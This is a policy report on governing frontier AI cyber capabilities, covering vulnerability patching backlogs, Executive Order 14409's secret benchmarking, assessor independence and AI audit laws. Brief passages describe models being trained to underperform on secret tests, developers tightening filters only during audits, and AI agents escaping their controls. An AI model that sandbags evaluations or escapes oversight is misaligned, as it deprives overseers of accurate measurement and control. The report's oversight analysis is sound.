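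By late October, Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to Jay Gazlay, a senior CISA official quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He argued teams can safely ignore most flaws and should focus on internet-connected systems and on flaws that attackers already exploit. If he is right, a low patching rate is less alarming than it looks. But he also said his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only crash a program, into one that let an outsider run commands. A flaw that is safe to ignore now may become urgent when a better model appears, so the clearinghouse would have to repeat its triage.

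Specialists doubt that sorting vulnerability reports is enough. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that some experts consider the government's promises overblown but think Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that the government and most private organisations still lack basic processes for handling flaws. An organisation won't benefit from better-sorted reports if nobody there is responsible for acting on them.

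### What CSIS and IAPS would do next

Two Washington think tanks have proposed ways to fill this gap. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends that Congress require organisations to find and patch flaws, or at least give them strong incentives to. It also recommends that Congress fund repairs for open-source projects, small firms and local utilities. The other think tank is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Kraprayoon works and Ee used to work. Their three tasks extend a report they wrote in 2025.

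Both plans involve public money and use government purchasing in different ways. CSIS would have agencies and AI companies agree on baseline security requirements for software. Six months later, the requirements would start to apply to all software that the federal government or its contractors buy. Suppliers would have to improve products that many other customers also use. Ee and Kraprayoon would have governments commit to buying defensive tools that reach a stated level of performance, which would give companies a reason to build them.

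CSIS is stronger on enforcement and evidence. It proposes a permanent, government-funded research centre that would manage data on break-ins and publish trends every quarter. It also wants nearly every organisation to strengthen its defences within months, which seems unrealistic for the utilities it describes as short of money, urgency and expertise. Ee and Kraprayoon are more realistic because they propose deciding whom to help first and sending people to do the work. A government could combine the two approaches by using purchasing rules for large suppliers and sending engineers to the organisations those rules won't reach.

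### Could such programmes replace restrictions?

The patching record suggests that defenders can't yet repair every flaw in time. If they could, a government would have little reason to restrict models. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years. Even if more than half turned out to be false or unimportant, as they did at curl, the rest would take well over a year. Both periods are longer than the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones, which most estimates from 2026 put at about three to eight months.

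This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and maintainers may deal with the most dangerous ones first. Finishing within the lag would still take a very large improvement. Ee and Kraprayoon treat restricted access as a way to give defenders time and don't propose dropping it. Glasswing relied on restricted access, which let its partners work on their code before the public had the model.

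The best argument on the other side is that some defences don't depend on patching a particular flaw. Gazlay says attackers still mostly get in with familiar methods, and recommends stronger identity checks on staff accounts, divided networks and closer monitoring of data leaving critical systems. These measures help against attackers using any model, including one that no government can restrict. A programme that funded them could eventually make some restrictions unnecessary, but hospitals would need staff and time to put these measures in place too.

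Programmes may also favour large firms. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Glasswing's first members were mostly large American companies. This may be reasonable, since a repair to a common operating system protects every small clinic that installs the update. But this approach does little for a utility with old, custom-built controls, and it can shift work onto weaker organisations. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) found that the large volume of AI-assisted reports was a much bigger problem for open-source projects than for companies such as Microsoft.

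Attackers who stole a list of unrepaired flaws could use it to break into systems. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's candidate flaws, but only 1,862 had then been reported to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported for lack of capacity. The unauthorised access to Mythos in April shows that such a theft is a realistic concern, although those intruders accessed the model and there is no evidence that they saw the list.

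Gold Eagle could create a similar target by pooling information about flaws from many companies. American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* describes a conflict between Gold Eagle's duty to share findings across government and the Treasury's promise to keep banks' scan results private and away from regulators. Banks that distrust the arrangement may not report their worst flaws. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned in July that the main federal legal protections for sharing such information were authorised only until 30 September.

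Anthropic's ledger shows one way to reduce the danger. For each unrepaired flaw, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. When it later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. A clearinghouse could use the same method to account for its work without circulating the flaws. It could also keep exploit code separate from the reports and delete it once a patch is in use.

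### Measuring whether a programme works

SRLabs (2026), a security research company, argues that findings should be judged by whether they reduce risk in the systems people use, which requires the maintainer to accept a report, release a fix and get users to install it. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of success, so a regulator should follow each confirmed flaw through these steps, count duplicates once, and use the maintainer's severity rating instead of the model's.

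CISA has published part of this information before. The Record (2024) reports that CISA's platform for flaws in federal agencies' systems received 7,058 submissions in 2023, of which 1,094 were valid, and that agencies fixed 872 of those, or 80%. The same three figures for Gold Eagle would show whether it does more than collect reports, though 80% isn't a fair target for volunteers who maintain free software.

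The time until a patch is installed matters more than the time until it exists. Suppose a vendor takes 60 days to patch a flaw in hospital software and hospitals take another 150 to install the patch. Halving the vendor's time reduces the total from 210 days to 180, or by 14%. Hiring engineers who halve the hospitals' time reduces it to 135, or by 36%, so a regulator that looked only at the vendor would fund the less effective option.

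The programme should report installation times by sector and size of organisation, because a good average could hide hospitals that got no help. It should also ask maintainers how many hours they spend on each valid report. It should record how many people can see unrepaired flaws and the age of the oldest serious one. If that age keeps rising while new reports arrive, the programme should scan less and spend the money on repairs.

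## Who should run the assessments and choose the trusted users?

Before a government can judge whether a new model makes society less safe, people have to test the model and find out how many hospitals and water companies are exposed. Someone also has to decide which defenders get the model early. In June 2026, a US executive order gave an intelligence agency the leading role in testing and left repairs mostly to other departments.

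### What the job needs

An assessor needs technical skill, because an unskilled tester will report that a dangerous model is harmless. It needs access to the model before release, preferably with the safeguards switched off. It also needs secret threat data, such as which gangs are trying to break into water companies and what tools they are using. And it needs to know enough about infrastructure to tell, for example, which pumps can be run by hand.

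Assessors' independence from both developers and government matters, because a developer gains if the assessment finds little danger and a government agency may want the model for its own use. Finally, somebody needs the legal power to obtain a model from an unwilling developer and make others act on the result. The ratings below are rough judgements about the typical member of each group.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Model access | Secret threat data | Knowledge of infrastructure | Independence | Legal power |
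|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | High | Full | Little | Little | Low | None over others |
| AI safety institutes | High if well funded | By agreement | Some, from partner agencies | Little | From developers | Usually none |
| Intelligence agencies | High in cybersecurity | By agreement | Most | Some | From developers, but they want the models too | Little over private firms |
| Infrastructure regulators | Low in AI | None | Little | Most | High | Strong in their own sector |
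| Federally funded research centres | High in cybersecurity | Through their sponsor | Through their sponsor | Some | From developers, not from their sponsor | None |

A developer can test its model every day but can't order a water company to install a patch. An infrastructure regulator may be able to give that order, but it probably has no staff who can run an AI agent against a simulated network.

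Choosing the early users requires a different kind of independence, because a developer can favour its best customers and a government can favour its political allies. CNBC reported in July, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the organisations Anthropic and OpenAI selected had often included major business customers. Those customers may also be the right choices, since large technology companies maintain widely used software, but outsiders can't easily tell why they were chosen.

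### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. The order's third section gives several agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests of AI models' cybersecurity abilities. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA.

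A developer with a new model can then ask the government whether the model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the release to partners, though some press accounts count it back from public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

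All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. But it leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used one of them against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that declines a review therefore breaks no rule in the order, but it knows the government has other powers it could use. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), warned in June that the voluntary steps could become de facto compliance expectations.

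The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at helping people make a pathogen but bad at hacking wouldn't qualify. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners and creates no rights enforceable in court, so a rejected company would have little basis for an appeal.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies other possible gaps. Major developers might not take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The short review is a realistic concern because AISI needed five months to prepare its Zero Energy range. A 30-day review can work only if the tests are ready before the model arrives.

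### A framework that few people have seen

The administration says it finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unpublished and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had a copy, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

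*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework would exempt cheaper open models. The government would then skip some models that nobody can withdraw after release, while reviewing models that their developers can still withdraw. The exemption is easier to defend if the exempt models are well below the threshold, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the threshold.

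Companies that want to become trusted partners are also confused. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. For example, a small firm that makes log-in software for hundreds of hospitals might be an ideal partner but have no way to find out what evidence to provide. Anthropic's requirements for its own access tiers are demanding, but they are published, so the firm can at least see what to prepare.

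Accounts differ on who makes the final choice. Two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, and one of them said future releases would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official replied that the timing and scope of releases rest "entirely with the companies". OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 suggests both accounts could be partly true. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out that OpenAI shared the names of its first partners with the government and released the model widely only after the administration gave it the go-ahead. OpenAI made each decision itself, but two weeks after the action against Anthropic, few companies would have felt free to decide otherwise.

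On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right called for the release of the White House AI framework. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they argue that a framework known only to the largest companies could strengthen those companies' position and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its regulator. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar case. The group Protect Democracy has sued for the document and the legal reasoning behind it, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

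Gold also reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions, although Forlini's sources said some smaller companies attended the August meeting. Being left out is probably a slight disadvantage for a firm whose models are far below the threshold, but it could be serious for one about to cross it, because that firm can't plan a release date or tell investors how long a review will take.

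### How much secrecy is justified?

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do badly on them, or stop just short of the threshold. A realistic test may also include unrepaired software flaws or techniques that the NSA learned by spying on a foreign hacking group. Publishing it would help attackers and reveal what the agency knows. Developers need confidentiality too, since reviewers may see trade secrets, and a company that feared leaks could refuse to take part.

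These reasons apply to the test material and perhaps to the threshold, but not to the deadlines, the agencies involved, the rules for handling a developer's data or the qualifications of a trusted partner. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, and the administration hasn't claimed that the whole framework is classified. The Croatian news site tportal, in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, relays an Axios report in which an official said the government won't necessarily publish unclassified material.

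The coalition's request is modest by comparison. Its letter asks for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and accepts that the government may withhold some portions for security or confidentiality. Governments already know how to separate a testing method from its questions. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, launched a programme in July that tests models on data it withholds from developers. The NSA could similarly publish the kinds of ability it measures and how to dispute a result, while keeping the tasks secret.

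### Separating the tester from the judge

Even under a published framework, the NSA's director would set the threshold and, on Mingyan Liu's reading of the order, also decide whether a model has passed it. This is the main complaint in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, which Liu wrote for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, in October 2026. She argues that this makes the process less credible because nobody outside it has the expertise and access to catch mistakes.

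The order is slightly ambiguous about who decides whether a particular model qualifies. It has the director determine the threshold, but a later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their model qualifies. The administration could therefore give that decision to someone else without amending the order. Liu's reading is still natural, since the order names no one else to decide.

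The NSA has its own interest in these models because its work includes breaking into foreign networks, and a model that finds unknown flaws would be very useful for that. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum signed three days after the order directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. This interest might lead the NSA to favour long reviews or make it reluctant to share what a model finds. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders cannot rule it out under the current arrangement.

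Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that do long-term technical work for a government sponsor, and her examples include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal use.

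After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. One criterion might be whether a company maintains software that many hospitals rely on, a question the small log-in firm could answer at once.

The criteria are easier to adopt, and there is little reason to delay them. The assessors would be an improvement, but they would be much more independent of developers than of the government. Liu herself notes that these centres already work with the agencies that the order put in charge of benchmarking. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a laboratory that relies on the department's contracts may hesitate to say that the NSA got something wrong.

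Outside assessors would be an even weaker check on the NSA if they shared its tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that the NSA misjudges ten models in 100 and an outside assessor catches seven of those mistakes, leaving three. If the assessor used the same faulty tests, it would repeat most of the mistakes, and close to ten would remain. The outside assessors would therefore need to write some of their own tests and report to someone other than the NSA, such as a congressional committee with security clearance.

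A different sponsor would also help by putting some distance between the assessor and the intelligence agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded centre under the Commerce Department. However, the centre would support export controls, so it would be advising the department that had restricted Anthropic's models.

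### The American and British testing institutes

The Commerce Department already has a testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the president told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It has useful relationships with the industry. In May the department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and NIST had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

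But CAISSI is very small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If a skilled tester costs $400,000 a year including computing, which is only a guess, CAISSI could pay for 25 testers and its British counterpart for 200. CAISSI also lacks a permanent head. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

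According to the Associated Press, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped appearing. On 16 October it did still issue guidance, with the NSA and CISA, on how developers can prepare for AI incidents, but the guidance contains no information about how any particular model performed.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress unwelcome findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. More money would solve the staffing problem, but without regular publication, outsiders couldn't tell whether White House officials had changed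 the findings.

AISI, which the British government created in 2023, has the money and published results that CAISSI lacks, but it has no legal right to test anything. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the American government had reviewed them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic didn't provide Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

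According to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, the White House made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is understandable if a model can find flaws that nobody else knows about. But British and American hospitals use much of the same software, so finding a flaw early at AISI could protect patients in both countries. The request also delays the work of AISI, which is probably the best-resourced public testing body, although the NSA may have larger undisclosed resources.

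### The legal powers of the EU's AI Office

The European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has the legal power that AISI lacks. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

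That power has limits that matter in the 2026 dispute over the Office's access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber models. The Commission could enforce the rules only from 2 August, months after Anthropic had begun offering Mythos to selected partners, so until then it had to rely on persuasion. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market, so a developer that offers a model only to American organisations may have no duty to show it to the Office, even though an attacker who stole it could use it against a hospital in Lyon. A right of access is most useful for models on general sale, and a regulator would still need voluntary agreements to see the most restricted ones.

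### Who knows about repairs

AISI, CAISSI and the NSA test what a model can do, while other bodies know whether hospitals have installed their patches and how long a water company would take to restore service. The American order covers model testing and cyber defence in separate sections. Its second section gives CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems. It also directs the agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The Treasury forms the clearinghouse for software flaws, and the budget office looks for grant money.

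Under the order, the NSA doesn't have to consider any of this when it sets the threshold. A model could become a covered frontier model even if every hospital had already repaired the flaws it can exploit, or stay below the threshold while thousands of hospitals remained exposed to it. The length of the government's review also doesn't depend on how long repairs take.

The two sections wouldn't be hard to connect, because CISA and the Treasury have duties under both. Paying for the repairs is harder because the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. CISA can direct federal agencies to act, but the order only lets it offer help to hospitals and utilities.

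The October guidance, which CAISSI wrote with the NSA and CISA, shows that these agencies can divide a task, although agreeing on voluntary advice is much easier than agreeing on whether to delay a product. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, under the guidance, companies send any legally required report of a cybersecurity incident to CISA and can choose to tell CAISSI and the NSA about AI agents that escape their controls.

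### How a joint assessment could divide the work

A joint assessment would give each body the part it can do best and require one office to combine the results. This is one possible division in the United States:

| Task | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model on replicas of real networks | CAISSI, with a federally funded research centre | Success rates and the price of an attack |
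| Describe current threats and run the secret tests | NSA | Attack scenarios and an unclassified summary |
| Count exposed systems and measure repair times | CISA and the regulator of each sector | Number of exposed organisations |
| Compare the policy options | Office of the National Cyber Director | A range of outcomes for each option |
| Nominate trusted partners | CISA and the sector regulators, using NIST's published criteria | A list with reasons |
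| Make the decision | One named official | A dated decision with an expiry date |

Suppose CAISSI finds that a new model can break into a replica of a hospital network through a flaw in its log-in software. The NSA reports that two gangs are targeting hospitals, and the health regulator finds that 600 hospitals still have the flaw. If a tenth of the unpatched hospitals install the patch each month, a three-month delay before general release leaves about 437 exposed (600 × 0.9^3). If the government also sends engineers who double the monthly rate to a fifth, about 307 remain exposed (600 × 0.8^3). A test of the model alone couldn't show that the engineers would add almost as much protection as the delay.

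The same count would also help with choosing partners, and the maker of the log-in software would come first. The developer could object to a nominee for having insecure accounts, and the NSA could object to one for having ties to a hostile state. Either should have to give its reason for rejecting a nominee to an official who can overrule the rejection. The NSA might have to give its reason in secret, but the nominee should at least learn which criterion it failed.

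Involving more agencies could slow the review, though they can do most of the work in parallel. As with the clearinghouse, pooled data would be a target for attackers, but the agencies can reduce this risk by sharing conclusions instead of raw data. For example, a health regulator needs to know that criminals are exploiting a certain flaw, but not how the NSA found out.

The larger risk is that six agencies will each wait for the others. A default rule would help by letting the developer release the model to the partners already agreed if the agencies haven't finished within 30 days. Since the process is voluntary, a firm deadline would also give developers a reason to take part. The rule would be dangerous if an agency lacked the staff to finish on time, so Congress would have to fund CAISSI and CISA properly before adopting it.

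The choice of lead office would affect which harms the assessment counts. In October the president created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An intelligence chief is well placed to judge what a foreign state might do with a model, but the health department would need a formal role to make sure the assessment also covers questions in its field, such as how many hours a rural hospital can work without its computers.

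## Who should audit the companies and the assessors?

Every participant in a joint assessment has to trust what someone else says or does. The testers trust the developer to supply the same model that customers use, the health regulator trusts hospitals to count their unpatched machines, and the public trusts officials who may keep their reasons secret. An auditor checks whether a company or an assessor did what it claimed. Audits vary widely in what they can establish, and most of those promised so far in the United States address the easier questions.

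### Three kinds of audit

A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own rules. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that when its filters flag an account, a person will review it within a day. The auditor needs the framework, the full list of flagged accounts, the review records and private interviews with staff. If reviewers missed the deadline for one account in ten, an auditor who checked 30 accounts at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96). The auditor has to choose the sample, because a company that chose it could leave the failures out.

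A performance audit checks whether the guardrails work as well as the company claims. The auditor can't establish this from records alone and has to attack the model. To do this, the auditor needs the exact version and filters that customers get, a copy without safeguards to show what the model could do if someone bypassed them, and a sample of real blocked requests to estimate how many were blocked by mistake. For agents, the auditor also needs a record of every step. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way.

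The auditor should run some of these tests from ordinary accounts without the company knowing which ones they are, because a developer could otherwise tighten its filters for the week of an audit. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test. The cheating came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on the road.

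An assessment audit checks whether a system-level assessment was sound. In the earlier example, the assessor estimated that 1,000 water companies would take 180 days to finish their repairs without help. The auditor would ask where that figure came from, rerun the calculation and see whether another plausible figure would change the preferred policy. The auditor would need the test results, the written assumptions and the repair records. The records belong to many organisations, so the auditor needs either a legal right to see them or the cooperation of the regulators who collected them. The auditor can later compare the forecasts with events. If an assessor's ranges were meant to contain the true repair time nine times in ten but did so only half the time, they were probably too narrow.

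A company can pass one audit and fail another. It might follow its framework exactly while its filters stop few attackers, because the framework sets a low standard. Or its filters might work as claimed while total harm still rises, because attackers have moved to a downloaded model.

### What Illinois, California and the White House have arranged

| Arrangement | What the auditor checks | Who picks and pays | What becomes public | After a bad finding |
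|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the developer's framework and the law's disclosure duties, every year from 2028 | The developer | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| California AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law, from 2029 | Not specified, so usually the audited company | Details about the auditor, but not its report | No penalty for the company; an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration |
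| California SB 813 | The risks of a model, if somebody requests an assessment | The assessed company may do both | The criteria for approving assessors | No set penalty |
| White House Accord | Whether a company's controls work as intended | The company | No duty to publish findings | A committee of the company's board is to see that staff fix the problem |

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to be audited. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish frameworks, but the law firm Akerman notes that neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as a significant step beyond those laws.

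The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides mainly for a compliance audit. A developer's framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to test its safeguards, but the auditor doesn't have to test them. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. But it may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read the files on the developer's premises. These restrictions are sensible for a file of unfixed software flaws, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a disputed conclusion.

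The law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. It doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve the same client or make clear whether a lucrative consulting contract counts as a financial interest. The developer also redacts the report before sending it to the state. Officials can ask for access, but the clause that grants it also allows redactions for trade secrets and security. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in officials' possession from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to get some of them, though the law doesn't explain how.

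A bad report isn't itself a violation, and the law doesn't require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations. But a bad report would help the attorney general prove that the developer broke its own framework. The maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the audit duty covers, since all of them earn more than $500 million. For most developers, the published summary will probably matter more than the fine. The audit also gives developers a new reason to keep their frameworks vague, because precise commitments are easier to break.

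California has started by regulating the auditors. AB 1405 and SB 813 both became law on 9 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit from 2029 must first join a state registry. Auditors can't assess systems they helped to build, and can't assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The final version's ban applies only while the audit is under way, so a lenient auditor could join the client as soon as it ends.

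The auditor's report must describe any material gaps in evidence or access. This is useful because a company that withholds records can't then claim an unqualified clean audit to anyone who sees the full report. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it.

Registration may also be expensive. The agency in charge expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the programme, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analysed an earlier version of the bill. Fees may cover the reasonable cost of running the programme. If 50 registered auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small group of security researchers might not be able to.

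SB 813 creates a more selective status, the "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of a model. By 2028 a state agency must write the criteria for granting and withdrawing it. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations. If somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit that met a recognised standard is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it. The organisations report each year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found in particular models. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version that would have had a new commission publish minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law has no such commission, so even a highly competent approved assessor could have no common standard to apply.

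Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, expects audit requirements to follow, and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". But the timing is awkward, because developers must start hiring auditors for Illinois in January 2028, the month California's criteria are due and a year before California's registry opens.

### The White House Accord

The chief executives or presidents of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to receive the reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, though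 Trump called it morally binding.

Under the Accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This could include a performance audit, which would go further than Illinois does. But the company decides what counts as intended, so a filter designed to stop 80% of attacks would pass if it stopped 80%, even if a rival's stopped 99%. The Accord also names no common auditor or testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*), so results from two companies may not be comparable.

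CNA (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with officials to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, and they committed to having minimum internal standards by the same day. They will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before the standards exist. The auditors could use that month to criticise the drafts, but they would then be judging rules they had helped to write.

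The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A government body could reduce the risk by writing the standards, and the Accord acknowledges that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, already includes third-party evaluation. If Congress passed an audit requirement equivalent to Illinois's, the state could accept compliance with the federal law in place of its own.

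Companies may not keep promises to one administration under the next. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked 16 companies in November 2024 whether they would keep the safety commitments they had made to President Biden, and only some explicitly said they would. Some evidence suggests the commitments encouraged more testing while they had political support, so the Accord may still achieve something in the short term.

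### Evaluators inside the company

Two of the signatories had already promised to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can watch staff decide whether to release a model and can question the engineer whose worrying test result was left out of the final report, while an auditor who visits once a year mostly sees finished documents.

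The Associated Press notes a weakness in this arrangement: the companies can limit the evaluators' access and dismiss them. An evaluator who wants to stay therefore has a reason to avoid the most embarrassing questions. An embedded evaluator's public objection to a release is more credible than an approval, because objecting puts the evaluator's job at risk, while outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator who approves saw everything.

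The American nuclear industry shows how to embed inspectors without this problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own staff at power plants, gives them unrestricted access and recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry. The plant's owner can't dismiss them, and they move to another plant after at most seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. They can still miss things, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Inspectors had been on site there for years, but nobody found the large hole that acid had eaten in the lid of the reactor vessel until 2002.

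Even without a law, a developer could give up some of its control over the evaluator by contract. The contract could give the evaluator a fixed two-year term, allow dismissal only for a stated cause, and require that a copy of the reason be sent to a regulator. It could also let the evaluator publish a list of the records it requested but didn't receive. A developer that wanted outsiders to trust its evaluators would have little reason to refuse these terms.

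Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights organisation, asked the Associated Press what role remains for government testers if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is to divide the audits. Evaluators embedded in a company can check compliance well because they see how decisions are made. Government testers are better placed to check performance because they can use the same secret tests to compare several companies' guardrails, and they don't lose a contract when a model fails.

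### The experience of the Digital Services Act

The closest tested precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines. Article 34 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their own systemic risks every year, including risks to elections, public health and children. Article 37 makes them pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance, including how they carried out the risk assessment.

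The rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor can't have sold the platform related consulting services in the previous year, must promise not to sell them in the next, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The platform can remove confidential passages from the public version, but the European Commission receives the complete one. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

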